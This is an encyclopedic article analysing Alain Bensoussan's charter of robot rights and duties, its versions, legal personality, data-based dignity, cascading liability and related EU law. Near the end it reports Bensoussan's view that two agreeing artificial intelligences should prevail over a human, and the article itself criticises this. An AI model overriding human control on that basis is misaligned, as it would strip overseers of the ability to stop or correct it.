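# Alain Bensoussan's charter of robot rights and duties

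## What the charter is, where it came from and how it was promoted

The *Charte des droits des robots* (Charter of Robot Rights) is a two-page text in ten articles by the French lawyer Alain Bensoussan. It would make certain robots legal persons, each with a name, an identification number, capital and a legal representative, and give them a narrow right to dignity tied to the personal data they store. Most of the articles, though, concern people. Makers, owners and users of robots would have to keep records, answer for damage, take out insurance and fit an emergency stop. The charter never became law. It circulated in several versions between 2013 and 2015, and the wording changed on important points, so any statement about its content needs to specify the version.

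Bensoussan, born in 1951, became a Paris lawyer in 1978 and built his practice on computer law and data protection. Courleux (2015), in *Maître Alain Bensoussan Code informatique, fichiers et libertés*, presents the annotated code of French data-protection law that Bensoussan edited. Lawyers call this law *Informatique et libertés*, after the Act of 6 January 1978 on which it rests. Bensoussan also founded Lexing, an international network of technology law firms. His data-protection background shows in the charter, where the only right spelled out for robots concerns data.

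### Persons without bodies, rules without force

Legal personality is the capacity to hold legal rights and obligations. Human beings have it, and so do companies and associations, which French law calls *personnes morales* (corporate persons). A company has no body or mind, but the law treats it as a person because this is useful. In a chapter for Kefi (2015), *Information Technology Ethics*, Bensoussan writes that legal personality lets a corporate person own assets, open a bank account, go to court and collect damages, even for harm to its reputation.

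Bensoussan's main argument is an analogy with company law. In *Interview d'Alain Bensoussan, Avocat spécialiste du droit numérique* (Auvray, 2017), he said that nineteenth-century lawmakers created a person distinct from each shareholder so that people could pool their investments, and he thought lawmakers could now do something similar for robots. He called the result the robot person (*personne robot*). A company's legal personality keeps its money separate from its investors' money, and doesn't require anyone to believe that the company can think. For example, suppose ten investors each put €10,000 into a limited company that runs a bakery. The company owns the ovens, and if it owes a flour supplier €30,000, the supplier sues the company, while the investors ordinarily stand to lose only what they put in.

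The charter is soft law, a term for charters, codes and guidelines that bind nobody unless people adopt them by contract or a legislature enacts them. Bensoussan explains why he chose this form in the chapter for Kefi's book, where he recommends charters as a way to deal with legal difficulties without waiting for lawmakers, but adds that ethical reflection cannot replace a body of legal rules.

### From a magazine column to a charter

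In January 2013 Bensoussan began a legal column in *Planète Robots*, a French robotics magazine. In the first instalment he asked whether robots have a personality, and he spent much of it on doubts. Making a robot a full subject of law would give it rights to property, privacy, bodily integrity and even the vote, which he thought made no sense as things stood. He also doubted that robots could be criminally liable, since criminal liability presupposes discernment and control over one's acts. On civil liability (the duty to compensate for damage), he wondered whether a robot could answer for harm except through its master, much as a child answers through its parents. He suggested exploring a status comparable to a company's.

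By 2020 Bensoussan was publishing director of Planète Robots. In an interview the magazine published that year, *Il est temps de doter les robots d'une raison d'être*, he recalled that his first column had called for a new legal personality with a name, a number and an IP address, together with rules on liability, record-keeping and dignity. The column does make the comparison with companies, but it contains none of these proposals.

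Bensoussan called for a charter in the May–June 2013 column, which took as its starting point an official report on the future of service robots in France. He expected the courts to settle most liability questions under the 1998 law on defective products. He was more worried about robots in the home. He argued that a domestic robot that films and remembers becomes an intimate of the household, and that existing data-protection law did not take enough account of this. He therefore wanted manufacturers to put a charter in place quickly, as an experiment, so that legislators could later build it into a much stricter legal framework.

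Bensoussan could cite a precedent, an ethics charter for robots that the South Korean government drafted in 2007 because it expected every Korean household to own a robot between 2015 and 2020. The draft was inspired by the laws of robotics in Isaac Asimov's science fiction. *Le droit à l'épreuve de l'intelligence artificielle* (Troi, 2017), a master's thesis in law, describes the two-page draft, which the government had still not published ten years later. Manufacturers would have to make robots traceable and let a human take back control at any moment. Users would have a right to the security of their personal data, but could not deliberately destroy a robot or use one to break the law. Robots would have to obey humans and not deceive them, and would have a right to an existence free of systematic violence.

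Bensoussan's charter also contains much of this: the records, the means of stopping the machine, the concern for personal data and the ban on illegal use. He knew of the Korean draft before his own text reached the press, so some borrowing seems likely. The two differ most in how they treat the robot itself. The Korean draft, as Troi describes it, protects the robot from violence, which Bensoussan's charter does not, and has no equivalent of the capital and legal representative that his charter gives the robot.

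In June 2013 Bensoussan's firm opened a department of robot law. Lawinfrance's *Alain Bensoussan-Avocats innove en créant le nouveau département Droit des robots* (2013) carried the announcement, which already listed giving robots a legal personality and identity as an aim. A few weeks later, in Le Monde du Droit's *Pour ne pas manquer ce nouveau tournant de l'histoire du droit* (2013), Bensoussan compared the moment with the birth of computer law thirty years before. Lawyers had then argued over whether copyright or patent law protected software, until an Act of 3 July 1985 added software to the works protected by copyright. He expected robots to force the same kind of change. In January he had found it hard to see how a robot could answer for anything, but he now said that intelligent robots would eventually have to answer for their acts as they gained autonomy in their decisions.

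Les Inrocks' *Pourquoi les robots auront bientôt des droits* (2013), published on 2 October, is the earliest known press report of the charter. Bensoussan told the reporter, Geoffrey Le Guilcher, that there were three generations of robots. The first consists of simple automatons, such as coffee machines, which he said need no new law. The second consists of automatons with sensors, among which he counted robot vacuum cleaners and driverless cars. The third adds artificial intelligence, and only this generation, in his view, deserves its own law. He proposed to identify these robots with social security numbers beginning with 3, since in France men's numbers begin with 1 and women's with 2. A "share capital" and an insurance policy would finance a fund for damage, with money coming, for example, from the robotics industry. In exchange, the charter would give robots a right to respect, dignity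 and identification.

That list includes more than the surviving texts do. From 2014 on, the charter limits the robot's dignity to the personal data it holds.

### The robot person by contract

Bensoussan also told *Les Inrocks* that he was already setting up the robot person by contract with clients who wanted it. A contract cannot create a legal person, because the law decides who counts as one, but two companies can agree to behave towards each other as if the robot were a person.

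A shopping centre that buys a cleaning robot could sign a contract with the manufacturer that gives the robot a name and a number, appoints a manager as its representative, requires a log of its operations, and obliges each side to pay €50,000 into a fund for repairs and claims. The two parties can enforce these terms against each other, so the shopping centre can sue if the manufacturer fails to pay its share. But the money legally belongs to whoever holds the account, because the robot cannot own anything.

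Now suppose the robot knocks over a passer-by, who loses €250,000. Under French law a contract creates obligations only between its parties, and she is not one of them, so the shopping centre cannot limit her to a claim against the "robot person" and its €100,000 capital. She can claim against whoever had control of the machine, or against the manufacturer if the product was defective, as if the contract did not exist. The law professor Didier Guével, in UP' Magazine's *Do we need a robot right?*, makes the same distinction between contractual liability, which protects those who buy or hire a robot, and liability in tort, which protects third parties whom it injures. The contract may still help the passer-by in practice, for instance if it obliges the owner to insure the robot and a solvent insurer pays.

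Troi nevertheless sees a use for this route. She argues that those who adhere to a charter could form a community and spread the notion of the robot person from contract to contract while they wait for a statute. Such contracts must, she adds, remain subject to public policy (*ordre public*), the rules that private parties cannot set aside by agreement. She supports the soft form more than the goal. She doubts that the time has come to recognise robots as legal persons, and thinks it more urgent to ensure that victims are compensated.

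How far Bensoussan got with his clients is unclear. Le Guilcher named none of them and described no signed contract.

### The versions

Three texts of the charter are dated. The printed dates are more reliable than the folder dates on the firm's website, where the text of August 2015 is in a folder labelled November 2013.

- V0.3, dated 2014. Bensoussan (2014), in *Charte des droits des robots*, marks it "en devenir", meaning that it was still in the making.
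- The text of 25 August 2015. Bensoussan (2015), in *Charte des droits des robots*, gives this one no version number.
- V5.0, dated September 2015. In this last of the three, Bensoussan (2015), in *Charte des droits des robots*, returns to numbering.

The ten articles of V5.0 match those of August 2015 word for word, despite the jump in version number from 0.3 to 5.0. Bensoussan revised the articles between 2014 and August 2015. He rewrote the definition of a robot, the article on the robot person, the undertaking required of makers and operators, and the list of people liable for damage. He changed one preposition in the article on dignity and left the other five articles unchanged.

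At least one text is probably missing from this list. Troi quotes an Article 2 in which the robot has "a legal personality of its own: the robot personality", but none of the three texts contains that wording. She may have quoted loosely, though it seems more likely that the wording comes from a draft no longer in circulation. The list also lacks the charter that *Les Inrocks* reported on in October 2013, which is known only from the magazine's short summary. No version later than V5.0 has been found.

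### Books, a talk and an association

Alain Bensoussan promoted the charter as part of a wider campaign for robot law, much of it alongside Jérémy Bensoussan, who headed the firm's robotics department. *Droit des robots* (Bensoussan and Bensoussan, 2015) sets out the case in 149 pages, and Jost (2016) reports in *Intelligence artificielle : un avocat milite pour la notion de "personnalité robot"* that the book presents the charter. The founder and the legal director of Aldebaran Robotics, the French company behind the humanoid robot Nao, wrote the prefaces. The pair followed it with *Comparative Handbook Robotic Technologies Law* (2016), a 370-page survey of several countries, and the 631-page *IA, robots et droit* (2019). If a revised charter exists, it is most likely in the 2019 book. Alain Bensoussan also gave a TED talk in November 2015, and *UP' Magazine* embedded the video in an article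 by Guével, who calls his approach premature.

The firm had also created the Association du droit des robots in January 2014 for academics, judges and company lawyers. The association planned five meetings for 2015, one to organise the year and one each on the personality of robots, driverless cars, drones and insurance (Association du droit des robots, 2015).

Corval, a doctoral researcher in political theory, interviewed eight roboticists and specialists in 2019. In *Les revendications de droits pour les robots* (2023), Corval writes that the few French associations promoting robot law were short-lived and barely active, and that most had ties to Bensoussan. Even Aldebaran's support was weaker than the prefaces suggest, since its managers backed the books but stayed very cautious about the legal solution in them.

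The charter also had a commercial side. Le Monde du Droit's *Alain Bensoussan Avocats : Robot* (2015) lists the draft charter alongside the firm's paid work, which included advising on the launch of a humanoid robot. For that client, the firm had concluded that the ordinary law on defective products covered the robot unless its software could be separated from the rest, and that a model sold to the general public would probably count as a toy. Corval's interviewees worried that the robotics industry might exploit the theme of robot rights, but Corval found this suspicion hard to establish.

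Bensoussan gave legal personality for robots less prominence when he wrote for industry. In a 2016 white paper for SYMOP, the French trade body for machinery makers, he and Champion mention it as one possible path but do not include it in their seven recommendations. The recommendations draw on hearings with industrialists, researchers and lawyers, and include black boxes and compulsory insurance, both close to articles of the charter.

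Bensoussan kept arguing in his own name for the legal personality of robots. He welcomed the European Parliament's resolution of February 2017 on robots as "electronic persons", and Rozenfeld (2021), in *IA : pour un droit de rupture*, still introduced him as an early advocate of personality for what he calls artificial beings. But he now put less emphasis on the charter's ten articles. In the 2020 interview with *Planète Robots*, he wanted each designer or user of a robot to write an ethical charter for it, build that charter into the robot's source code, and make the robot's purpose public.

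## What counts as a robot, and what rights the charter gives it

Articles 1 to 3 define the robot, make it a legal person and give it a right to dignity. That right grew out of a concern about human privacy, but the definition leaves out some of the machines that hold the most private information about their users.

### Which machines qualify

In V0.3, the 2014 draft, Bensoussan defined a robot as an intelligent machine that can take decisions "not reducible to automatisms", moves autonomously in public or private places and acts in concert with human beings. In V5.0, of September 2015, he dropped the phrase about automatisms and described a robot as a machine with artificial intelligence that takes autonomous decisions. He also relaxed the condition on movement, requiring only that the robot be able to move, so a machine sitting on its charger clearly counts.

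Neither version specifies how much independence makes a decision autonomous, though this affects which machines count as robots. In *Faut-il conférer la personnalité juridique aux (robots) androïdes ?* (2024), the law lecturer Pierre-Emmanuel Audit grades robot autonomy from weak to strong. In the weakest sense, even a factory robot that assembles car parts is autonomous, since it works without human intervention. A Mars rover does more, because it finds its own way round rocks, but it still runs a program whose designers tried to foresee every obstacle. A more autonomous machine also learns from its mistakes. The Mars rover would probably fail the 2014 test, since its choices reduce to automatisms, but it might pass the 2015 one. Bensoussan may not have meant to widen the definition, but the new wording makes it easier to argue that a fairly simple machine is a robot.

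All the conditions apply together. Here is how four familiar machines do under V5.0:

| Machine | Autonomous decisions | Autonomous movement | Acts in concert with people | A robot under the charter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot vacuum cleaner | Limited: it picks a route | Yes | Barely | Probably not |
| Self-driving car | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pepper, a humanoid | Depends on its software | Yes | Yes | Depends on its software |
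| Chatbot with no body | Arguably | No | Yes | No |

In an October 2014 interview with the magazine *Emile & Ferdinand*, Bensoussan again excluded the vacuum cleaner, this time along with robot lawnmowers. The charter's text is less clear, since a vacuum cleaner moves by itself and chooses where to go. The best reason for leaving it out is that, although it works around people, it hardly works with them.

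Self-driving cars are an easier case, although Bensoussan classed them with vacuum cleaners in 2013. By October 2014 he was citing them as robots that already dealt with people in the street. In 2021 he told Rozenfeld that two cars from the same manufacturer would behave differently if one had learned to drive in London and the other in Paris. Such a car would meet even the stricter 2014 wording. It also acts in concert with people, at least in the sense that a passenger chooses the destination.

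Pepper is a small humanoid robot made by Aldebaran. Audit mentions one that works as a receptionist in a Belgian hospital, can lead people to different places and responds to some emotions and body language. It therefore meets the conditions on movement and on interacting with people, but whether it makes autonomous decisions depends on its software. Pepper would probably not qualify if it only played back scripted answers, but it might if it ran a learning system, so a software update could make it a legal person.

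A chatbot doesn't meet the charter's definition of a robot because it can't move. Other definitions would exclude it too. Slama, in *Les robots-androïdes, de quels droits fondamentaux ?*, quotes one by the jurist Nathalie Nevejans, who requires a physical machine that perceives, decides and learns, but treats autonomy as optional. The exclusion is awkward for Bensoussan's purposes because people tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages, which is the kind of information Article 3 is supposed to protect.

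He later became less strict about requiring a robot to have a body, though none of the surviving versions of the charter reflects this change. In March 2017 he wanted a system of identification for software robots as well as physical ones. In an interview published in *Relation Homme-Robot* (Piveteau, 2020), he said that neither physical nor software robots should deceive the person they deal with.

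### The robot as a legal person

Article 2 of V0.3 calls the robot a legal person "with rights and duties". V5.0 calls it "an artificial being" with "a particular legal personality" and drops the reference to rights and duties. Both versions give the robot a name, an identification number, a capital and a legal representative. V5.0 adds that the representative can be a company or a human being.

Under the charter, the hospital's Pepper might have a registered name, a number beginning with 3, €20,000 set aside for damage, and the hospital as its representative.

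The deletion has a limited effect, because any legal person must be able to hold some rights and obligations. But the 2014 wording raises the question of which rights the robot has, and the charter specifies only one. The word "particular" makes it easier to argue that the robot has only the rights its special status includes. In July 2015 Bensoussan told the law review *Recueil Dalloz* that he wanted a new category between persons and things, with a status matched to the robot's capacities and social role.

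In *Data security and privacy en matière de robot*, an article for the review of the French gendarmerie, Bensoussan (2015) still held that a robot could claim certain rights and owe certain legal obligations, and that its representative could defend its interests in court. He also proposed a register of all intelligent robots in contact with the public, and a "robot civil status" that would link each one to a responsible person.

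The charter doesn't specify who issues the number, how large the capital must be, when the robot's personality begins and ends, or who appoints the representative. The last gap is the most serious for Article 3, because nothing in V5.0 stops a manufacturer from representing its own robots, and the manufacturer may be the company that misuses their data.

### Dignity as a matter of data

Article 3 places the personal data that a robot stores under *Informatique et libertés*, the French data-protection law. It also gives the robot a right to respect for its dignity, limited to those data. The data are kept *in* a robot in V0.3 and *by* a robot in V5.0. The later wording fits the new term "artificial being" but probably changes nothing in practice. In the gendarmerie article, Bensoussan still places the duties of data-protection law on people and companies, such as the robot's owner and the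 publishers of its applications.

Bensoussan's argument for this right starts with robots in the home. In his May–June 2013 column, he had called the domestic robot an "intimate" of its user. In the *Emile & Ferdinand* interview, he gave the examples of a robot reminding someone with Alzheimer's disease that a grandson's birthday is coming up, or telling an autistic child that a brother has arrived. To do this, the robot has to hold information about health and family life. Bensoussan concluded that protecting this intimacy meant protecting the robot's memory.

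By late 2015 Bensoussan was calling service robots "concentrators of intimacy". Someone setting one up may tell it about their allergies, medical treatment and daily routine, as well as what they like to eat, read and listen to. He went on to describe the robot as an extension of its user's personality, so its dignity comes from the people around it.

The worry is reasonable. *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions* (2025), drawing on a research review and focus groups, reports that a robot's constant presence at home can make people feel watched, and warns that companies, malicious outsiders and domestic abusers could misuse the data it collects.

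If a man takes a hammer to a new robot that holds no personal data, Article 3 does not protect the robot. He has to pay for the damage if it belongs to a neighbour, but he can smash his own robot as he likes. The South Korean draft charter would have given the robot at least some protection.

The approach of Kate Darling, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, would do the same. Slama recounts that when Darling asked people at a workshop to mistreat Pleo, a small robotic dinosaur, they felt uneasy or refused. In Corval's summary, Darling would restrict what humans may do to lifelike machines, in case people get used to cruelty. The robot would get no legal personality and, strictly speaking, no rights. Bensoussan has borrowed from Darling, and told Auvray in 2017 that a robot is not a toaster but a companion. Yet his charter does almost the reverse of what she proposes,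 since it makes the robot a person but does not protect it from physical attack.

The case changes a little if the robot holds a year of family recordings. Article 3 leaves open whether destroying the data would violate the robot's dignity. It would be strange if it did, because a family that wiped its robot before selling it would be wronging the robot, even though data-protection law lets people have their data erased in many situations. The article makes more sense as a protection against misuse.

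In the next case, a repair technician misuses a home robot's data by copying six months of recordings without permission. Existing law already covers this, though Article 3 seems made for it. The people in the recordings have their own right under Article 8 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which Horstmann et al. (2020) quote: "Everyone has the right to the protection of personal data concerning him or her." Bensoussan himself points out that a robot counts as a data-processing system under the French computer-fraud Act of 1988, which punishes fraudulent access and misappropriation of data with prison, and that the robot's owner can file a complaint.

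The best argument available to Bensoussan for giving the robot its own right, though he doesn't spell it out, is that it adds someone who can sue. If the technician copied the memory of a care-home robot that had recorded forty residents, their visitors and the staff, each person would have a right only over the data about them. Most would never learn of the copying, and some residents might be too ill to bring a claim. The robot's representative could go to court once, for the whole memory. This would also fit the analogy with companies, which sue in their own name.

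The right might also help within the family. EU data-protection law does not apply to purely personal or household activities, so it may not cover a husband who listens to his wife's conversations with the family robot. A separate right belonging to the robot could, in principle, apply to him.

Still, the gain looks small. The French data-protection authority can already investigate without a victim's complaint, associations can bring some claims on behalf of groups, and French civil law protects private life even between spouses. The robot's representative would also quite likely be the husband in the family case, and probably the management in the care home, which may have reasons to keep the leak quiet. The right could do much only if the representative were independent of the owner and the manufacturer, which no version of the charter requires. Corval calls the protection the charter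 gives the machine rather vague and symbolic, which seems fair.

### From stored data to mistreatment

Bensoussan soon broadened this meaning. In his March 2017 column, he defined the "digital dignity of robots" as a ban on using artificial intelligence to violate human dignity, which goes well beyond stored data. The ban would cover, for example, an algorithm that humiliates job applicants without keeping any record of them. Under this definition, it is hard to see in what sense the dignity belongs to the robot.

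At this stage Bensoussan did not think robots could be hurt. In *Le droit des robots de l'I.A. et la robohumanité* (2017), he wrote that they have neither consciousness nor sensitivity, and that robot personality was in no way meant to make machines equal to humans.

A year later, in the Planète Robots column *Le droit naturel base de la personne robot ?* (2018), Bensoussan looked for a deeper foundation in natural law, the idea that some rights follow from the nature of a being and don't depend on what a state enacts. He described robots as a new species, each one free to make decisions and distinct from every other, and wanted manufacturers to build them with "Dignity by design". Slama, who takes the possibility of rights for future androids seriously, reports the appeal to natural law with a question mark in brackets. The doubt is understandable, because Bensoussan had written the year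 before that robots have no consciousness, which matters a great deal if rights follow from a being's nature.

In the 2020 interview with Planète Robots, Bensoussan applied the idea of dignity to both people and robots. He said designers should make robots that respect people's dignity, freedom and privacy. But as robots' intelligence came closer to human intelligence, he said, it would also be necessary to protect the robots, for example from mistreatment. On this view, the hammer case could have a different answer if the machine were advanced enough. In a 2021 conversation with Rozenfeld, he still wanted any future law on robots to include a right to dignity, though he didn't define it.

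### David Gunkel and the single right

The American philosopher David Gunkel uses the proposal to argue that a right can be narrow. In *2020: The Year of Robot Rights*, Gunkel (2020) complains that people hear "robot rights" and assume it means all human rights. One could propose, he writes, that domestic social robots "like Alexa" have a right to privacy to protect the family's personal data, an idea he credits to Alain and Jérémy Bensoussan. Granting this one right would not mean that "we also need to give it the vote". Alain Bensoussan also dismissed votes for robots in his first column.

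Gunkel gets the purpose of the proposal right but changes the details. The charter refers to dignity, not privacy, and Amazon's voice assistant Alexa would not count as a robot under Article 1 because it cannot move about.

Gunkel relies on the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld, who divided rights into four elements. The owner of a laptop, for example, has a claim that other people leave it alone, a privilege to use it, a power to sell it, and an immunity against anyone else selling it. A robot could have one of these without the rest. Gunkel describes the Bensoussans' right as either a claim to privacy or an immunity from disclosure. A claim would give the technician a duty not to copy the recordings. An immunity would go further and could mean that nobody, perhaps not even a court, had the power to order their release. Article 3 reads more naturally as a claim, and a general immunity would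 be hard to reconcile with the charter's requirement elsewhere that records be kept so that people can reconstruct accidents.

A robot can have rights even if it can't ask for anything. Philosophical Disquisitions (2017), a blog, notes in a discussion of Gunkel's work that legal systems often give rights to people who cannot communicate their wishes. A robot's right could be a duty on others not to interfere without permission from someone authorized to give it. Under the charter, that person would presumably be the robot's legal representative.

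Gunkel's point about logic seems plainly correct. *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights* (2020) takes the same piecemeal approach, surveying people on eleven possible rights as separate statements, including privacy and protection from cruel treatment. But the Bensoussans' proposal is an odd example of a robot having rights, because it is the family who benefits. *Robot Rights?* (Birhane and van Dijk, 2020) argues for discussing human welfare instead, and Article 3 could be rewritten as a rule about human welfare with very little loss.

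A narrow right may also expand over time. Audit warns that once the law treats a human-looking machine as a person, the machine could gradually acquire elements of human personality, even if lawyers resist. By 2020, before any legislature had adopted the charter, Bensoussan's own idea of dignity had shifted from stored data to mistreatment.

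## What the charter asks of makers, owners and users

Articles 4 to 10 are mostly about people. Articles 8 and 9 require the robot to have insurance and an emergency stop, which people must buy and install. The other five articles also depend on people to carry them out. Although the 2014 draft, V0.3, called the robot a legal person with "rights and duties", it gave the robot no duty that it could perform on its own.

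Article 4 covers anyone who designs or operates a robot, for money or for free, as a job or a hobby. Because the charter is soft law, its duties bind only those who agree to it. A student who agreed to it, built a companion robot and gave it to her grandfather would have the same duties as the robot maker Aldebaran.

### Keeping records

Article 5 deals with traceability, meaning the records that let an investigator reconstruct an accident. The manufacturing documents for hardware and software must be kept in intelligible form for as long as the robot is in use and for five years afterwards. The record of each operation need only be kept for one month. The article doesn't specify who must keep these records, or who takes over the files if the manufacturer goes bankrupt.

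Bensoussan gives no reason in the charter for the short limit of one month, but French law generally sets the same maximum for recordings from security cameras in public places, a rule that a data-protection lawyer would know well. In *Les droits de l'homme de l'intelligence artificielle*, Bensoussan (2017) wanted robots to record their major and minor actions, as an aircraft's black box records a flight, but acknowledged a conflict with privacy because tracing the robot also traces its user. For example, if a home robot logs that it handed over a sleeping pill, the log is also a medical record. He called for a balance between traceability and anonymity but did not propose one.

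One solution would be to delete ordinary records quickly but stop deleting them as soon as an accident happens. The charter has no such rule. The closest provision is Article 7, which requires everyone on the charter's list of liable people to keep an inventory of incidents they know about that could have serious human or economic consequences. "Could have" covers near misses, such as a robot dropping a kettle of boiling water next to a child. But the inventory doesn't preserve the robot's log, and although the article is titled "Transparency", it doesn't require anyone to share the inventory.

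### Who answers for damage

Article 6 presumes that the user is liable for what the robot does, unless proven otherwise. It then applies the ordinary law of human liability to a ranked list of people, an arrangement called ordered liability (*responsabilité en cascade*). Bensoussan changed the ranking between the two versions of the charter and proposed different schemes elsewhere.

| Text | Who answers, in order |
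|---|---|
| Charter V0.3, 2014 | User; funders of the robot's capital; owner; designer of the intelligent systems |
| *Recueil Dalloz* interview, July 2015 | Supplier of the artificial intelligence; user; owner, if different from the user |
| Charter V5.0, September 2015 | User; maker of the AI platform; makers of the hardware and software components; owner |
| *Planète Robots* column, 2017 | The robot itself |

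The 2014 list surprisingly leaves out whoever made the robot's body. If an arm snaps because of a bad weld, the list may include nobody who had anything to do with the arm. It also puts the people who funded the robot's capital second, with no stated limit on what they owe, which fits badly with Bensoussan's own analogy with limited companies. V5.0 corrects both points by adding the component makers and dropping the funders.

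In his interview with *Recueil Dalloz* on 30 July 2015, Bensoussan gave a different order of liability. He said the supplier of the artificial intelligence should be liable first, followed by the user, because an intelligent robot can learn, and then the owner. The manufacturer would remain liable for safety defects. But V5.0, dated September 2015, put the user first again. Bensoussan also said in the interview that existing law could handle most of the robots then in use. He thought the difficult cases were ones like a road accident in a car that was driving itself, where it may be unclear who owes the compensation.

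Starting with the user makes some sense, because the victim can usually find the user easily and the user decides where the robot works and what it does. But the user may be a family that doesn't know how the software works and so can't show that it failed.

The presumption in Article 6 could nevertheless be more lenient on users than existing French law. Under that law, anyone who has the use, direction and control of a thing is liable for the damage it does, even if they prove they were careful. Article 6 does not specify what the user must prove to avoid liability. If a legislature enacted it and a court accepted proof of careful use, some victims would be worse off than they are under current law.

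In the 2017 column, Bensoussan made the robot liable to the victim "in principle". If the robot had a certificate, it would only be presumed liable, except in cases of fraud. A presumption can normally be rebutted, so certification would give the robot a possible defence, presumably as a reward for testing. In 2020, however, he told Planète Robots that liability would inevitably follow a ranked order and would not necessarily fall on the designer. A year later, in the interview with Rozenfeld, he wanted the robot to be liable without fault and its insurance to pay, much as French motor insurance compensates a pedestrian hit by a car.

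### One accident under both versions

Suppose that on 1 March a care robot in a nursing home turns too fast and knocks over a visitor, who breaks her hip. Her damages come to €180,000. The robot has €50,000 in capital, half from the nursing home and half from the manufacturer. A leasing company owns the robot, and a software company supplied its artificial intelligence. The visitor's lawyer writes to the home on 10 April, but the charter's one-month period for keeping the record ended on 1 April, so the home may already have deleted it.

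Under both versions, the visitor starts with the user. The charter doesn't define "user", which could mean the nurse who gave the robot its instructions, or even the resident it was helping, but the nursing home seems the most natural choice. The visitor doesn't need the record, because the law presumes that the home is liable. Without the record, the home will struggle to show that the software was to blame, and will probably owe the whole €180,000 under either version.

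Now suppose a technician happened to save a copy, which shows that the robot's vision software mistook the visitor for a curtain. If this is enough to clear the home, the versions diverge:

- **Under V0.3**, the claim passes to the people who funded the robot's capital. The nursing home is one of them, so it comes straight back into the case, together with the manufacturer. They might owe the full €180,000 or only the €50,000 they put in. If it is only €50,000, the leasing company is next in line for the other €130,000, although all it did was buy the robot. The software company comes last.
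- **Under V5.0**, the claim passes directly to the software company, whose program caused the accident.

The later version is clearly better here, but it doesn't say when a claim passes to the next person on the list. That person might have to pay only if those above are not liable, or also if they have run out of money. Suppose the record is lost, and the home owes everything but goes bankrupt after paying €100,000. The visitor might be able to claim the other €80,000 from the software company, or she might lose it. The presumption also covers only the user, so she would have to make her case against anyone else under ordinary law, perhaps without the record.

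Neither list includes the robot. Article 6 refers to "the liability of robots", but it makes only people and companies answer for the damage and never requires the robot to pay. The robot's €50,000 therefore has no stated purpose. The fund for damage that Bensoussan described to *Les Inrocks* in 2013 does not appear in the 2014 or 2015 texts. The money could cover the first part of every claim or serve as a reserve for when everyone else is insolvent. It could also become a limit on what victims recover, which matters to the claim that legal personality for robots would shield their manufacturers.

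Article 8 would probably help the visitor more than the ranking would. It requires robots to be insured for the damage they might cause, by a "notoriously solvent" insurer. If the policy covers €1 million and the insurer pays promptly, the visitor gets her €180,000 and the companies can argue afterwards about who bears the cost. But the article sets no minimum cover, so a €100,000 policy would satisfy it and leave her €80,000 short.

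Under the 2017 scheme, the visitor would claim against the robot. Its capital would cover less than a third of her loss, so it makes sense that Bensoussan's next priority in the same column was a suitable insurance system. The 2021 no-fault version would suit her best, because she could be compensated without anyone first working out what the software had detected. The record would matter mainly to the insurer, if it tried to recover its payout from the software company.

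### Stopping the robot and staying within the law

Article 9 requires safety systems that allow an emergency stop. In his 2017 column, Bensoussan explained that this could be a physical button or a command by voice or smartphone, so that a human could control the robot at any moment. A button seems safer for bystanders, since a visitor to a nursing home won't have the robot's app. A robot stopped while lifting a patient out of bed must hold her steady or lower her gently, so the emergency stop has to do more than cut the power.

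Bensoussan later told Rozenfeld that when two artificial intelligences agree on a decision, they should prevail over the human, who should decide only in the rare cases where they cannot agree. This is hard to reconcile with the emergency stop, which is of limited use if the machines can overrule the person pressing it.

Article 10 forbids anyone using a robot to commit illegal acts, either directly or "by simple abstention". The ban on direct acts adds little to existing law, but the mention of abstention could matter with a home robot. In France, failing to help someone in danger can be a crime, so a man who ignores a robot's alert that his father has fallen may have broken both the criminal law and the charter.

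### From a promise to source code

Under Article 4, designers and operators promise to respect the charter's principles in V0.3, but in V5.0 they promise to implant those principles in their robots and make the robots respect them. The V5.0 promise is as close as the charter comes to giving the robot duties of its own.

Some of the charter would be easy to build into a robot. It can log its operations, encrypt personal data and be made not to start if its insurance has lapsed. Article 6 can't really be built in, because it ranks who is liable, and courts would have to apply that ranking. Article 10 would be very difficult to build in, because the robot would have to recognise when its user was asking for something illegal. Carrying a television out of a flat, for example, could be theft or part of a house move.

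In 2020, Bensoussan proposed publishing each robot's purpose, or *raison d'être*, and writing it into the source code. The idea borrows from the Pacte Act, a French law of 22 May 2019 that lets companies adopt a purpose beyond profit. Planète Robots quotes the purpose of the tyre maker Michelin, which is to offer everyone "a better way forward". A sentence like that can guide a board of directors, but a programmer could do little with it until someone turned it into behaviour that can be tested.

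Some of Bensoussan's examples are much harder to implement than others. He suggested that robots should work only in interaction with humans, and that self-learning algorithms should not make individual decisions without the possibility of human intervention. An engineer could make a robot wait for a person's confirmation and then test whether it does. He also wanted robots to respect human dignity, which is much harder to specify. If a care robot finds a resident undressed and unsteady on her feet, it might have to choose between leaving the room to respect her dignity and staying to keep her safe.

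Also, much of a learning robot's behaviour comes from training rather than source code, and training leaves its results in millions or billions of numbers that nobody can read as rules. The maker could train the robot towards its purpose and test the result, though tests can't cover every situation. The maker could instead put a separate program between the learning system and the motors to block certain movements. This is more dependable, but it works only for rules that someone can state exactly, such as a maximum speed within a metre of a person. Language models have since made it possible to give a machine its purpose in ordinary sentences, which influence its behaviour but don't guarantee it.

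The maker would also have to prevent owners and software updates from removing the purpose. Publishing the purpose wouldn't be enough unless an independent inspector could check that the robot's behavior matches the published text.

In 2021 Bensoussan went further and told Rozenfeld that designers should instil all human rights in robots. He said people think this is science fiction, yet nobody disputes that a self-driving car must know the highway code. The comparison only partly supports him, because human rights, unlike a numerical speed limit, often conflict, and judges disagree about how to weigh them.

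### The same duties in EU law

Several of these duties now have counterparts in binding EU law, although as of December 2026 some of the most important of those laws do not yet apply. But EU machinery law required an emergency stop on most machines long before Bensoussan wrote Article 9, so the article added little for most robots that count as machinery. The current rules are in a 2006 directive, which a new regulation will replace on 20 January 2027, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026).

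EU liability law starts at the other end of the chain, with the manufacturer. The Product Liability Directive of 2024 makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault, and it counts software as a product. National laws must apply it to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, while robots already on the market by then remain under the older rules. In the nursing-home case, the visitor could sue the robot's manufacturer and the software company together, without following a ranking. If they refused to disclose relevant evidence after a court ordered them to, the court would presume that the product was defective. The nursing home's own liability would still depend on national law. The EU has no general requirement to insure robots, though it requires insurance for motor vehicles.

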